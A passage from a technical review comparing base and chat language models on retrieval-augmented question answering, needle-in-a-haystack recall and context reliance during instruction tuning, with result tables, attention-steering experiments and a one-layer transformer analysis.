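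The researchers prompted each model to extract the answer from one of the documents and to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. They ran each chat model in plain text, as they did the base models, and again in its own chat template, except for Falcon's chat version, which has no fixed template. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and articles.

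The researchers put the base models' advantage at 20% on average, which they had not expected, since most RAG systems use chat models. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions:

| Family | One document: base | Chat, plain text | Chat, template | Ten documents: base | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.88 | 16.06 | 3.36 | 31.46 | 21.08 | 1.52 |
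| Llama 3 | 27.03 | 8.52 | 14.40 | 28.70 | 28.25 | 19.35 |
| Mistral | 24.26 | 20.04 | 18.17 | 28.87 | 34.82 | 26.79 |
| Falcon | 17.13 | 15.68 | – | 22.33 | 20.98 | – |

The results behind this average vary widely. Across all numbers of documents, the base version of Llama 2 beat the plain-text chat version by 9.2 points on Natural Questions and 17.9 on TriviaQA. For Falcon, the gaps were 1.9 and 7.5 points. Mistral was the exception on Natural Questions, where its chat version beat the base version by 2.5 points, though it lost by 5.8 on TriviaQA. In plain text, the chat version led only with three or more documents. In its template, it led with four documents and with eight, but averaged about two points behind the base version.

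The largest gap, 37.5 points for Llama 3 on TriviaQA, arose mostly because the chat version wrote random text when given fewer than four documents and no template. It answered 2.6% of the questions correctly with two documents and 58.6% with ten. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how well the model uses documents.

### Right answers that were not in the documents

The retrieved passages often lacked the answer. A single passage contained it for 25.0% of the Natural Questions items and 39.2% of the TriviaQA items, and ten passages contained it for 60.9% and 70.5%. With one document, a model that followed the prompt could therefore score at most 39.2% on TriviaQA. The base version of Llama 2 scored 55.9%, so on at least 16.7% of the questions it gave a correct answer that the document did not contain.

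Cuconasu and colleagues call this recall from parametric memory. It is useful to someone who only wants the right answer, but it violates the prompt's instructions. For an assistant that should answer only from a firm's own documents, each of these answers would be a violation, yet each is scored as correct in the accuracy figure.

The researchers therefore also measured the negative rejection rate, which is how often a model replied "NO-RES" when the documents did not contain the answer. The base version of Llama 2 seldom refused, while its chat version, prompted in plain text, refused 30.2% of such TriviaQA questions when given one document. Mistral's chat version, prompted with its template, refused 43.0% on Natural Questions, also with one document. Models usually refused less often when given more documents. For the chat version of Llama 3 in plain text, the rate on Natural Questions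 fell from 45.2% with five documents to 13.5% with eight. Falcon almost never refused. Tuning made most of the models more likely to refuse, but even the tuned models answered most of the questions they should have refused.

A model can also be wrong to refuse. One question asked which Microsoft tool was an alternative to the User State Migration Tool for smaller migrations, and the answer, Windows Easy Transfer, was in the documents. The base version of Mistral gave that answer, but the chat version, prompted with its template, replied "NO-RES". The negative rejection rate doesn't count errors like this one because it covers only questions whose documents lack the answer.

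Cuconasu and colleagues removed the refusal option from the prompt to see how much it affected accuracy. They describe the chat models' improvement as slight, but for Llama 2 it was large. The average gap between its base version and its plain-text chat version shrank from 9.2 to 4.2 points on Natural Questions and from 17.9 to 8.0 on TriviaQA. More than half of the base model's advantage in this family therefore came from the chat model's response to the refusal instruction. The base models still did better in most comparisons. The researchers also mention that chat models did slightly better in an earlier experiment, where the prompt always included the document with the answer.

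Comparing scores with and without documents is another way to separate reading from recall. The researchers asked the same questions with no documents, telling the models to answer from their own knowledge. These are the percentages of correct TriviaQA answers, first without documents and then with ten:

| Family | Base | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 55.6 → 63.9 | 37.3 → 49.0 | 41.7 → 25.7 |
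| Llama 3 | 57.4 → 65.1 | 25.5 → 58.6 | 54.9 → 50.1 |
| Mistral | 60.7 → 65.9 | 47.2 → 60.6 | 49.3 → 58.3 |
| Falcon | 41.1 → 48.2 | 27.8 → 39.3 | – |

The base models were already ahead without any documents. In plain text, each chat model gained more from the ten documents than its base version did. This is partly because the chat models started lower, and Llama 3's low start looks like another format failure. Even so, the results don't show that tuning made these models worse at reading documents. A good part of the base models' lead comes from giving remembered answers in a form the scorer accepts.

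The results in the template are worse for the chat models. Adding ten documents lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 16 points and Llama 3's by almost 5. Cuconasu and colleagues report that Llama 2 rarely refused in its template, so refusals cannot explain much of the drop in its accuracy.

### Asking for proof, and how scoring treats long answers

When a second prompt asked the models to quote a passage as proof of their answers, all four base models beat their chat versions on both question sets, and Mistral's base version led by 3.4 points on Natural Questions. Cuconasu and colleagues regard this result as stronger than the first. It is more consistent, but the gaps for the two Llama families were much smaller. Llama 2's average gap on Natural Questions fell from 9.2 to 3.4 points, and Llama 3's on TriviaQA fell from 37.5 to 16.8.

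The proof prompt also included a worked example and allowed 200 tokens for the response, up from 15 on Natural Questions and 50 on TriviaQA with the original prompt. Any of these changes could have helped the chat models. On Natural Questions, Llama 2's chat version in plain text gained 9.4 points and its base version gained 3.6, as one would expect if the 15-token limit or the lack of an example had held the chat version back.

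The 15-token limit penalises models that begin with a polite phrase. In one example, the prompt asked who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*. The chat version of Llama 2, in its template, began "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which uses about nine tokens. A slightly longer opening would cut off the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues blame such verbosity for the low scores in the template, and suggest that models learned it in training for conversation, where longer replies can help the user. A longer limit would not have helped in this example, however, because the chat model named Danny DeVito, who played the part in a film. The base model correctly named Burgess Meredith.

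Scoring a response by searching it for an accepted answer can also favour base models. A chat model that gives the right answer in words that aren't on the accepted list scores zero, so "Fourth Dynasty" fails if the list contains only "4th Dynasty". TriviaQA accepts up to 400 forms of some answers, but Natural Questions is stricter, so an answer that is rephrased rather than copied is more likely to be marked wrong there. The scorer also ignores any text after a right answer, so a base model that answers and then starts to write another question is not penalised.

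Verbosity and strict matching do not seem enough to explain the lowest scores. With the proof prompt and ten documents, the chat version of Llama 3 answered 38.0% of Natural Questions correctly when prompted in plain text and 0.7% when prompted in its chat template. The documents contained the answer to about 61% of the questions, and 200 tokens should be enough for a short answer even after a long preamble. Because the model's weights were the same in both runs, a difference this large suggests that the responses broke down in some way the scorer could not handle, rather than that the model could not read the documents.

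The proofs are weak evidence that an answer came from the documents. Cuconasu and colleagues computed how often the answer appeared inside the quoted proof, a measure they call coherence. On Natural Questions with one document, Mistral's rate was 36.7% for the base version and 50.1% for the chat version in plain text. On TriviaQA with ten documents, the base version had the higher rate, 68.0% against 58.6%. But a coherent answer can be wrong. Given the Penguin question with the proof prompt, both versions of Llama 2 quoted the same document, which mentions both actors, so DeVito and Meredith both counted as coherent. With the chat template, most rates were close to zero, partly because answers included phrases such as "The answer to the question is", which never appear in a Wikipedia passage.

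Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that tuning trades accuracy in RAG for trustworthiness. The refusal results support part of this, since the chat models more often obeyed the instruction to refuse and scored lower as a result. The broader claim that supervised tuning and preference training damage a model's ability to do RAG goes further than the evidence. The researchers tested small models compressed to 4-bit precision and used only Wikipedia documents. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, although the paper appeared at an ACL workshop in 2026.

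### Finding one sentence in a long text

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* avoids several of these complications with a needle-in-a-haystack task. Wang and colleagues inserted one sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text. In their example, the text is about addiction, and the needle recommends eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. The prompt then asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco. Because the expected answer is whatever the needle recommends, a model can hardly get it from memory. Every prompt contains an answer, so the model never has to refuse.

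The score compares the output with a list of keywords from the needle:

recall error = 1 − (keywords that appear in the output) / (all keywords)

They averaged this error over 400 tests per model, combining 20 text lengths with 20 positions for the needle. They tested eight models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, in both the base version and the developer's chat version. For the main comparison, they also wrote the opening words of the answer ("The best thing to do in San Francisco is") and let the model continue, so a chat model could not begin with a polite phrase.

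With plain-text prompts, the eight chat models had low error rates, from 0% to 3.9%. One had an error rate of 1.8%, compared with 13.1% for its base version. All eight had higher error rates with the chat template. The smallest increase was from 0.6% to 0.8%, and the largest was from 0.7% to 15.3%. With the template, six of the eight made more errors than their base versions.

When Wang and colleagues kept the template but left out the opening words of the answer, the 15.3% error rose to 28.0%, and another model's error rose from 0.8% to 7.6%. Most of the others changed by about a point or less. The figures without the opening words are closer to ordinary use, because a user's prompt does not normally contain the first half of the answer.

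The same weights found the sentence nearly every time in plain text, without the markers for user and assistant, which suggests that tuning had not erased the ability to find it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the template masks this ability. In this task, the template is the only difference between the two prompts, so there is good evidence that it causes the errors. It is harder to establish how it causes them.

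### Attention to the user's text

To test their hypothesis that tuning teaches models to give the user's text less weight, Wang and colleagues measured attention. When a model writes a token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, and tokens with more weight have more influence on that head's output. They separately added up the weight on the user's tokens, which include the long text, and on the assistant's tokens, which are the opening words of the answer. They took both sums when the model chose its first new token.

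The measurements cover one head in a middle layer of each model, the one that gave the most weight to the user's tokens in plain text. For prompts with a template, the weight on the template's own tokens was left out and the rest rescaled to add up to 1. In every model, the user's tokens received a smaller share of the weight with the template than without it, and the assistant's tokens received a larger share.

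Part of the drop could come from how the researchers chose the heads. They picked each one because it gave the user's text a lot of weight in plain text, and a head chosen for a high value in one condition will tend to have a lower value in another. The shift also appeared in models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 that made no errors at these text lengths, so a model can pay less attention to the user's text and still find the needle.

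They then tested whether moving attention back would help. In one head per layer, they multiplied the weight on every token outside the user's text by a factor α between 0 and 1, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1:

new weight = old weight / Z for user tokens, and α · old weight / Z for all others

Here Z is the sum of all the weights after the multiplication. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the user's text and 0.4 elsewhere. With α = 0.1, the weight elsewhere falls to 0.04, so Z is 0.64 and the user's share rises to 0.6 / 0.64, or about 0.94.

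The method needs custom code for each head, so the tests cover only the two smaller Llama 2 chat models. The scores below measure recall on the needle task. QuAC is a set of questions about a passage, and DROP is a reading test that also requires adding, sorting or counting facts from the passage.

| Model and task | Template | Template with steering | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, needle | 0.9917 | 0.9935 | 0.9975 |
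| Llama-2-13B-Chat, needle | 0.9207 | 0.9375 | 0.9578 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, QuAC | 0.1330 | 0.1340 | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, QuAC | 0.1180 | 0.1230 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, DROP | 0.4422 | 0.4416 | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, DROP | 0.4620 | 0.4584 | – |

Steering recovered about 31% of the loss caused by the template in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Wang and colleagues chose the best of six values of α for each model on the needle task itself, so these gains look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. The gains on QuAC were half a point at most. On DROP, the two models got worse by 0.06 and 0.36 points. The researchers suggest that forcing attention onto the user's text might impair other abilities, but these losses are as small as most of the gains.

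The steering experiment is evidence that low attention to the user's text contributes to the errors in Llama 2, but it leaves more than half of the loss unexplained and does not cover the newer families or the model with the largest loss. The earlier version's abstract described the attention bias as a partial cause of the decline, but the NeurIPS 2025 abstract describes the decline only as "associated with" a bias towards different roles. Wang and colleagues also used their attention measure to find training examples that depend on the user's text and mark them with a special token.

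### The format that users get

Both studies found that changing only the prompt format could change a chat model's results more than tuning did. On Natural Questions with one document, Llama 2's chat version scored 7.8 points below its base version in plain text, and using its chat template lowered its score by another 12.7 points. Llama 3's chat version, however, did better with its template when there were few documents, because it wrote nonsense in plain text.

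Plain text is the better format for testing whether tuning removed an ability, and the template is better for predicting what users of a chat product will see. The low scores in the template would matter to a firm choosing a model for a RAG system even if they came from the format rather than a loss of ability. The firm should measure them with its own scoring, though, since a customer would accept an answer that begins "Based on the provided documents".

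The experiments with false statements have the same problem. Pandere and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues used plain text for both versions, so the chat models' resistance to one-sentence falsehoods might be different in a template. If the template makes a model give less weight to the user's turn, where RAG systems often put their documents, the model could follow false passages less often but also miss more true ones. However, Han and colleagues, who did use templates, found that most chat models were more susceptible to a false paragraph in the user's turn than in the assistant's, so less attention in one head doesn't reliably mean less influence on the answer.

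The chat models that Cuconasu and colleagues tested usually scored below their base versions even in plain text, while most of those that Wang and colleagues tested scored the same as theirs or slightly below. The tasks probably explain the difference. Stored knowledge helped a lot in the Wikipedia experiment, and the chat models lost points by refusing to answer or by wording their answers differently. None of that applies to the needle task, which tests little besides finding a sentence. It is also much easier than finding information in most real documents, because the question repeats the needle's words.

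### Evidence from newer models

More recent studies cover parts of this comparison, though none of those below gives an untouched base model and its chat version the same retrieved documents. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the chat template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually substantially. The test used 200 mathematics questions with the same worked example in both formats and no documents. The template can therefore lower accuracy even without retrieval, and this general loss could account for some of what Wang and colleagues attribute to attention to the user's text.

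Base models can also outperform their chat versions on tasks without retrieval. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared base and chat versions of models from families including Qwen3 and Llama on a set of medical calculations. With one worked example, every base model except the smallest Qwen3 beat its chat version. Similarly, most of the base models in the Wikipedia experiment were ahead when they answered without documents.

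Refusals remain a problem in current chat models. *MuninAI* (2026) tested Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with and without five retrieved research abstracts in the prompt. All three did worse with the abstracts, by 0.211, 0.176 and 0.306 on the paper's scoring scale. When the retriever missed the relevant document, the Qwen models tended to conclude that the information was unavailable. Qwen3.6 declined to answer 74.9% of the questions with retrieval and 22.6% without, and Qwen3.8 declined 49.8% and 4.0%. The Llama 2 chat model from 2023 had refused less than a third of the questions it should have. The Qwen models seem far more inclined to answer only from the documents they are given, but the tasks and prompts were different, and without base versions the comparison can't show whether tuning caused this.

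Two studies tested a related ability, adapting to a prompt that calls for something other than the model's usual output. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that released chat models were worse at this than their base versions, although they could still learn ordinary tasks from examples in the prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that more of this ability was lost when training pressure was stronger. Neither study used retrieved documents, and following a description of someone's opinions is a different task from finding a date in a passage. Still, the results suggest that a chat model may use its prompt well for one purpose and poorly for another.

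Further training with a search engine can remove the chat version's early advantage. *Search-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 models to search while they reason. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, the chat versions started ahead and learned faster, but the base versions reached about the same final score. At 14 billion, the trained base model averaged 0.479 over seven question sets and the trained chat model 0.433. When trained without search, the base model scored 0.357 and the chat model 0.339, so search added 0.122 and 0.094 respectively. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the base model catching up and sometimes overtaking. The paper suggests that the chat model's prior knowledge may limit how well it generalises to questions that need several steps of reasoning. The training curves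 alone cannot test that explanation, since the two versions also differ in style and in how readily they explore new ways of answering.

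## Reliance on context during supervised instruction tuning

If reliance on documents rose early in supervised tuning and then fell back, comparing the base model with the finished chat model would miss both changes. Goyal and colleagues therefore tuned a model themselves and tested it every 50 training steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. They used no preference training, so the results reflect supervised tuning alone.

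The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, for at most two epochs, or passes through the data. Most runs used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training small matrices added to them. The researchers saw the same pattern when they updated all of Llama-2-7B's weights on TULU.

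At the same checkpoints, they recorded the model's average score on four standard benchmarks: GSM8K for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge, ARC-Challenge for reasoning, and SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage that contains the answer. They left GSM8K out of the Alpaca runs because tuning on Alpaca does not improve the model's score on it.

### The three conflict sets

Goyal and colleagues built new tests because they found faults in the existing ones. Software that swaps names in a passage often misses some mentions of the true answer, which leaves a passage that contradicts itself. In another set, a language model had written the passages, but most of them gave the answer near the beginning, where it is easy to find. The new sets are:

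| Set | Contents | Example | Context's answer | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 500 lives of real people, in which a program swaps names and other details | Enrico Fermi, born in Vinci in 1452, paints the Mona Lisa | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| World events | 400 questions about invented events in passages by ChatGPT, with the answer at varied positions | An earthquake in 2030 destroys most of Kabul, and the Afghan government moves the capital | Herat | Kabul |
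| Quotations | Instructions to end a famous saying with a different word | "Absence makes the heart grow", to end in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |

The quotations come from an existing task called Memo Trap, part of a collection of tasks on which larger models tend to do worse.

The context's answer counts as correct in all three sets, but a fall in reliance on context means something different in each. On the biographies, the model may have become better at resisting falsehoods, whereas on the quotations it is failing to follow an instruction. The passage about Kabul reads like news from after the model's training ended, and the model cannot check it. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the best balance between context and memory depends on the application.

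### The rise and the fall

When Llama-2-7B was tuned on TULU, the share of world-events questions on which its output contained the context's answer rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training, then declined gradually. On the quotations, the share rose from 40% to 70% before falling, and the biographies followed the same pattern. Overall, the model's reliance on context rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Goyal and colleagues call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion, and they found it with all three base models and all three instruction datasets.

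The average benchmark score kept improving long after reliance on context had begun to fall. SQuAD, one of the four benchmarks, tests reading, but its passages agree with the facts, so a model that answers from memory loses no points when it knows the answer. A developer who watched only the four benchmarks would see steady progress and have no reason to stop training.

When the test was repeated with an added instruction to answer "based on the input context only", reliance on the context fell in a similar way. Under that instruction, the passage's answer is the correct one, so growing scepticism about the passage does not justify the decline.

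The early rise is harder to interpret. Goyal and colleagues put every question in the instruction template of the dataset they were tuning on, and the base model had not been trained on that template. Some of the rise from 40% to almost 90% may come from the model learning to answer in the expected format, since a base model that rambles gives neither answer. This can't explain the later fall, because by then the model had been answering in the right format for some time.

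They also measured attention to the context in Llama-2-7B during tuning on Alpaca, averaged over all layers. It rose and then fell, as reliance did. They make no causal claim, because in a deep network information from the context spreads to later tokens, so attention to those tokens also carries some of it.

### Four explanations for the fall

Goyal and colleagues ran a series of experiments to find the cause, mostly with Llama-2-7B and Alpaca.

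Overfitting to repeated examples does not explain why reliance on the quotations declined, because reliance peaked well before the end of the first epoch, when the model had not yet seen every example once. Ordinary forgetting does not fit either, because it would lower performance on tasks unlike the training data from the start, and here performance rose first.

Instruction data contain facts, and a model tuned on the fact that Paris is the capital of France might be more reluctant to accept a passage that names Lyon. The researchers tested this with another conflict set, in which made-up historical passages give the wrong capital for a country. They removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention countries or their capitals, tuned the model on the rest, and still saw its reliance on the passages rise and then fall. The model had therefore become more inclined to answer from memory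 even about facts that the tuning data did not contain.

To test whether the model simply had too little practice using an input text, the researchers tuned it on only the roughly 30% of Alpaca's examples that include one. Its reliance on the world-events passages still fell after an initial rise. Benchmark scores were also lower, as one would expect with so much less data.

SQuAD is a stronger test of this explanation because every question comes with a passage that contains the answer word for word. Tuning on it should teach a model to use the passage if any dataset would. Reliance on the capitals passages rose and then fell during this run too, while the SQuAD score improved.

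**Examples whose context repeats stored knowledge.** A model that has already learned an answer can produce it without using the context. Goyal and colleagues contrast two training examples. In one, the context says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument Emmy played. The other replaces Emmy with Einstein. A model needs the context to answer the question about Emmy, but one that has learned about Einstein can answer the second question without it. Training rewards the answer "violin" equally in both cases, so the Einstein example does not train the model to use the context.

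They call an example context-critical if the context is essential for the whole answer. In practice they measure this by the perplexity of the correct answer when the context is missing. Perplexity is the standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of n tokens, it is:

perplexity without context = exp( −(1/n) · [log p(a₁ | question) + log p(a₂ | question, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | question, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)] )

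A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Suppose that, without the context, a model gives "violin" a probability of 0.5 for Einstein and 0.02 for Emmy. If "violin" is a single token, the perplexities are 2 and 50, so the question about Emmy is much closer to being context-critical. The result also depends on the model, since a passage about Lionel Messi's career is redundant for a model that can already name the country he plays for and essential for one that can't.

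A context can also become redundant partway through an answer, because during training the model predicts each token from all the earlier correct tokens. If the context names a country and the instruction asks for its top five goalscorers, the first name reveals the country, and the model can recall the other four. Counting each name as one token, suppose that without the context the first has a probability of 0.02 and the others 0.5 each. The perplexity without the context is then the fifth root of 50 · 2 · 2 · 2 · 2, or about 3.8. If the context is instead a table of scores and the instruction asks for the five best players in it, no name helps the model predict the next. All five would have a probability of 0.02, and the perplexity would be 50.

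The researchers then removed the 25% of Alpaca's examples whose answers had the lowest perplexity without context. During tuning on the rest, reliance on the world-events passages barely fell. When they did the same with SQuAD, reliance on the capitals passages did not fall. As with the context-only data, benchmark scores were lower than after tuning on all of Alpaca.

The filtering experiment is the study's best evidence about the cause, because changing the training data made the fall disappear. The smaller size of the filtered dataset is an unlikely explanation, since the context-only version of Alpaca was smaller still and the fall remained. However, an answer can have low perplexity without context for reasons other than stored knowledge, such as being formulaic or being given away by the question. The experiment shows that easily predicted examples matter, and stored knowledge is the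 most plausible reason many of them are easy to predict.

It also doesn't explain the timing, since the redundant examples are in the data from the first step, yet reliance rises at first. Goyal and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of a one-layer transformer, in which the context-critical examples dominate the early updates and the redundant ones dominate the later ones. They also tried adding counterfactual examples and tuning only some of the weights, but the gains were limited.

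Using a different measure, Wang and colleagues found few context-dependent examples in instruction datasets, which also suggests that such data seldom force a model to read the context. For each response, they summed the attention from each token to the user's text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and called the example context-dependent if the average across tokens was above 0.6. Only 10% of the examples in ShareGPT (a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT), 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM passed. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff, and at 0.5 WizardLM's rises to 34%. They also come from one small reference model's attention, and the earlier experiments showed that attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. They are not comparable to the 25% of examples that Goyal and colleagues removed, because that was a fixed cut and not an estimate of how many examples are redundant.

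### When tuning stops

For Llama-2-7B, the overall effect of instruction tuning on context reliance depends heavily on which checkpoint the developer releases. The checkpoint at the peak is 30 percentage points more reliant on context than the base model (60% against 30%), while the one from the end of the run is only about 5 points more reliant. A study of only one of these checkpoints would find either a large effect or almost none.

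On these figures, tuning never left the model less reliant on context than it was at the start. Its reliance rose by 30 points, then fell by about 25. The ICLR paper's title, which says instruction tuning "may not actually improve" context reliance, fits this better than the title of a workshop version by Goyal and colleagues, which says tuning "can worsen" it. Reliance worsened only relative to its peak, in the later part of training.

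Two studies can find opposite effects on reliance only if it falls below its starting level in one of them. For example, two developers might tune the same base model, which follows the context in 40% of conflicts. One stops when the rate reaches 60%, and the other continues until it falls to 30%. The first chat model is then 20 points more reliant on context than the base model and the second is 10 points less reliant, though reliance followed the same path during tuning.

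The effect of tuning also depends on how often the base model already follows context. The base models that Pandere and colleagues tested followed most one-sentence falsehoods, so their reliance on context could fall much more than it could rise. The base version of Llama-2-7B that Zhang and colleagues tested seldom followed altered passages, so its reliance on context could rise a lot. The tests differ too much to place these results on one curve. They are compatible with reliance on context rising and then falling, but they do not show that this happened in those models.

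Outsiders usually can't check where on the curve a released model's training stopped. Goyal and colleagues tried two learning rates and chose the one with the higher average score on the standard benchmarks. A developer who chose the stopping point the same way would tend to stop after reliance on context had begun to fall, because the benchmark scores were still rising then.

Recent comparisons of base models with their finished chat versions find both increases and decreases in reliance on context. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how often models go along with a belief in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. Most base models followed the belief at least as often as their chat versions, but the chat version of Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1% more than the base version did. Fouilhé and colleagues had also found an increase for Qwen3-8B using different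 prompts, so the unusual direction probably comes from how Alibaba trained the model. Possible causes include a different stopping point or a different mix of data.

The stopping point can't easily account for all the results. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 pair, the base version followed the context much more than the chat version when the prompts varied how certain the speaker sounded, but much less when they varied the evidence the speaker cited. Both results could still fit a rise and fall in reliance on context if the peak came at different times for different kinds of statement, but nobody has tested that in this pair.

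*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that whether tuning makes context more or less influential depends on the test. On a dataset called LRE, a supplied context lowered the performance of base models from three families by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%. The chat versions were less influenced by the context, with losses of 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. On a second dataset, WVS, tuning made the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more consistent but those of Gemma-2-9B less consistent.

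### Newer models and later studies

The three base models and three instruction datasets all date from 2023, and the largest model has 7 billion parameters. The curves also cannot show whether preference training and RLVR restore reliance on context or reduce it further. Reliance was still declining after two epochs, and with longer training it might have levelled off or fallen below the base model's.

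Goyal and colleagues show two conversations in which newer OpenAI models contradicted a supplied article, although the user had told them to rely on it. In one, o1-mini named Kahlo where the article gave Klimt, and in the other, GPT-4o named thymine where the article gave guanine. The failure therefore occurs in later models, but two examples can't establish how common it is or whether supervised tuning caused it.

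*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) extends the study, without replotting its curves, by comparing four models across SFT, DPO and RLVR on three datasets. Supervised tuning made the models more likely to use contexts that were long, fluent and similar to the question. The later stages strengthened or removed these preferences, depending on the training data. A single reliance rate does not show such changes, because tuning may raise the use of one kind of context and lower the use of another. The findings could also help explain why Pandere and colleagues' chat models rejected short falsehoods but accepted well-written passages.

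*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) attributes the problem to the data, as Goyal and colleagues do. Its model, PIC-LM, was trained on instruction pairs whose responses had to keep strictly to the supplied claims, and it still followed its context closely after tuning. This supports the general idea that the choice of examples decides the outcome. It is weaker evidence for Goyal and colleagues' specific explanation, because PIC-LM's examples differ from ordinary instruction data in more than how predictable the responses are without context.

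In an experiment on newer models, tuning had the opposite effect. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents. Depending on the run, none, four or all eight came from the same field as the question and the rest came from other fields, so the runs varied the documents' relevance but not their number.

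The researchers then tested the models on new questions with documents supporting the right answer, documents supporting a wrong one, and no documents. Models that had trained with more relevant documents did better when the documents were right. They did significantly worse when the documents were wrong or absent, across model sizes and fields. Training with useful documents therefore made these models more dependent on them, which seems to contradict the SQuAD run, where every passage was useful and reliance fell.

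The two results are compatible. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared finished models from different runs, while Goyal and colleagues followed one run over time. Reliance could rise and fall in every Qwen3 run and still end higher in the runs with relevant documents. The questions may also differ in how much the base model already knows. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a base model is likely to know many of the answers, but it has more to learn from the documents when the questions are hard exam questions in law or health. More of the Qwen3 examples would then be what Goyal and colleagues call context-critical.

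The two experiments also measure different things when the documents are wrong. In the Qwen3 study, the models trained with relevant documents did worse even when tested without documents, so they had less knowledge of their own to use. Uzunoglu and colleagues expect this, because a model that can read an answer in its context during training has less need to store it in its weights. Some of their models may have followed a misleading document because they did not know the right answer. Goyal and colleagues asked mainly about well-known facts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, so their curves are better evidence of whether a model prefers the document or its own knowledge when it has both.

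## A one-layer model of why reliance on context rises and then falls

To explain why reliance on context rises before redundant examples reduce it, Goyal and colleagues studied a transformer small enough to analyse with algebra. It has one layer and one attention head, and it reads at most three tokens.

### How the model combines context and memory

The three tokens are a context c, a subject s and a relation r, for instance Bangkok, Thailand and capital. The model predicts the answer at the last token by adding up what each token contributes, weighted by attention:

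z = p_c · v(c) + p_s · v(s) + p_r · v(r)

Each v is a list of scores, one for every possible answer, and the three attention weights add up to 1. Softmax then turns the total scores into probabilities, so P(a) is e^(z_a) divided by the sum of e^(z_b) over all possible answers b.

If the prompt contains Tokyo, Russia and capital, v(c) favours Tokyo, and v(s) favours Moscow if the model has memorised that Moscow is Russia's capital. The answer depends on how the model divides its attention between Tokyo and Russia. Training can change that division through the key-query matrix, and can change v(c) and v(s) through the value matrix. The output layer stays fixed.

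Each token's embedding, the vector that represents it, has a part of its own and a part that it shares with all tokens of the same type:

φ(c) = √½ · c̃ + √½ · θ_C  and  φ(s) = √½ · s̃ + √½ · θ_S

The shared parts let training on some facts affect others. An update that raises attention along θ_C raises it for every context token, including tokens that never appeared in the tuning data.

The analysis relies on several simplifying assumptions. The parts of the embeddings are at right angles to each other. At the start, the model splits its attention equally between the context and the subject, with none on the relation. All wrong answers receive the same score, so examples of the same kind behave alike. Each subject appears only once in the data. Whenever a training example has a context, the context gives the right answer, so the model never trains on a conflict.

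Goyal and colleagues also assume that the model memorised some facts in pretraining. They take this from a theorem by Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024).

### Three kinds of training example

The kinds differ in which token predicts the right answer before tuning starts. Let δ_C be the probability that the context token gives the right answer when it has all the attention, and let δ_M be the same probability for the subject token of a memorised fact.

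| Kind | Input | Context token alone | Subject token alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-critical | c, s, r | δ_C | No better than chance |
| Redundant | c, s, r | δ_C | δ_M, more than twice δ_C |
| Recall-only | s, r | – | Close to 1 for a known fact, close to 0 for a new one |

The paper calls the redundant examples non-context-critical. With K possible answers, δ_C must also exceed 3/(K − 1), roughly three times chance.

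### The propositions and the theorem

Proposition 1 covers tuning on context-critical and redundant examples, with at least as many of the former, while the value matrix stays frozen. Only attention can change. Write p for the attention on the context, so that the subject gets 1 − p. The push that one example gives to attention along θ_C is proportional to

p(1 − p) · m, where m = [v_a(c) − v_a(s)] · (1 − P(a))

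and a is the right answer. The bracket is the lead that the context token has over the subject token in supporting that answer. It is positive for context-critical examples and negative for redundant ones, because memory is the stronger predictor there. The factor 1 − P(a) is large when the model still gets the example wrong, and p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as attention settles on one token.

At the start, the model is unsure about the context-critical examples and already fairly good at the redundant ones. The upward push is therefore larger, and the first update moves attention towards the context. Proposition 1 then claims that, for some learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each update), the direction reverses at the next step:

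θ_Cᵀ(−∇L)φ(r) > 0 at step 0, and < 0 at step 1

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the key-query matrix. The same expression with θ_S has the opposite sign at both steps.

Theorem 1 applies this to a conflict. It takes a memorised fact, adds a context that contradicts it and did not occur in the tuning data, and tracks the context answer's share of the probability that goes to the two rival answers:

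M = P(context's answer) / [P(context's answer) + P(stored answer)]

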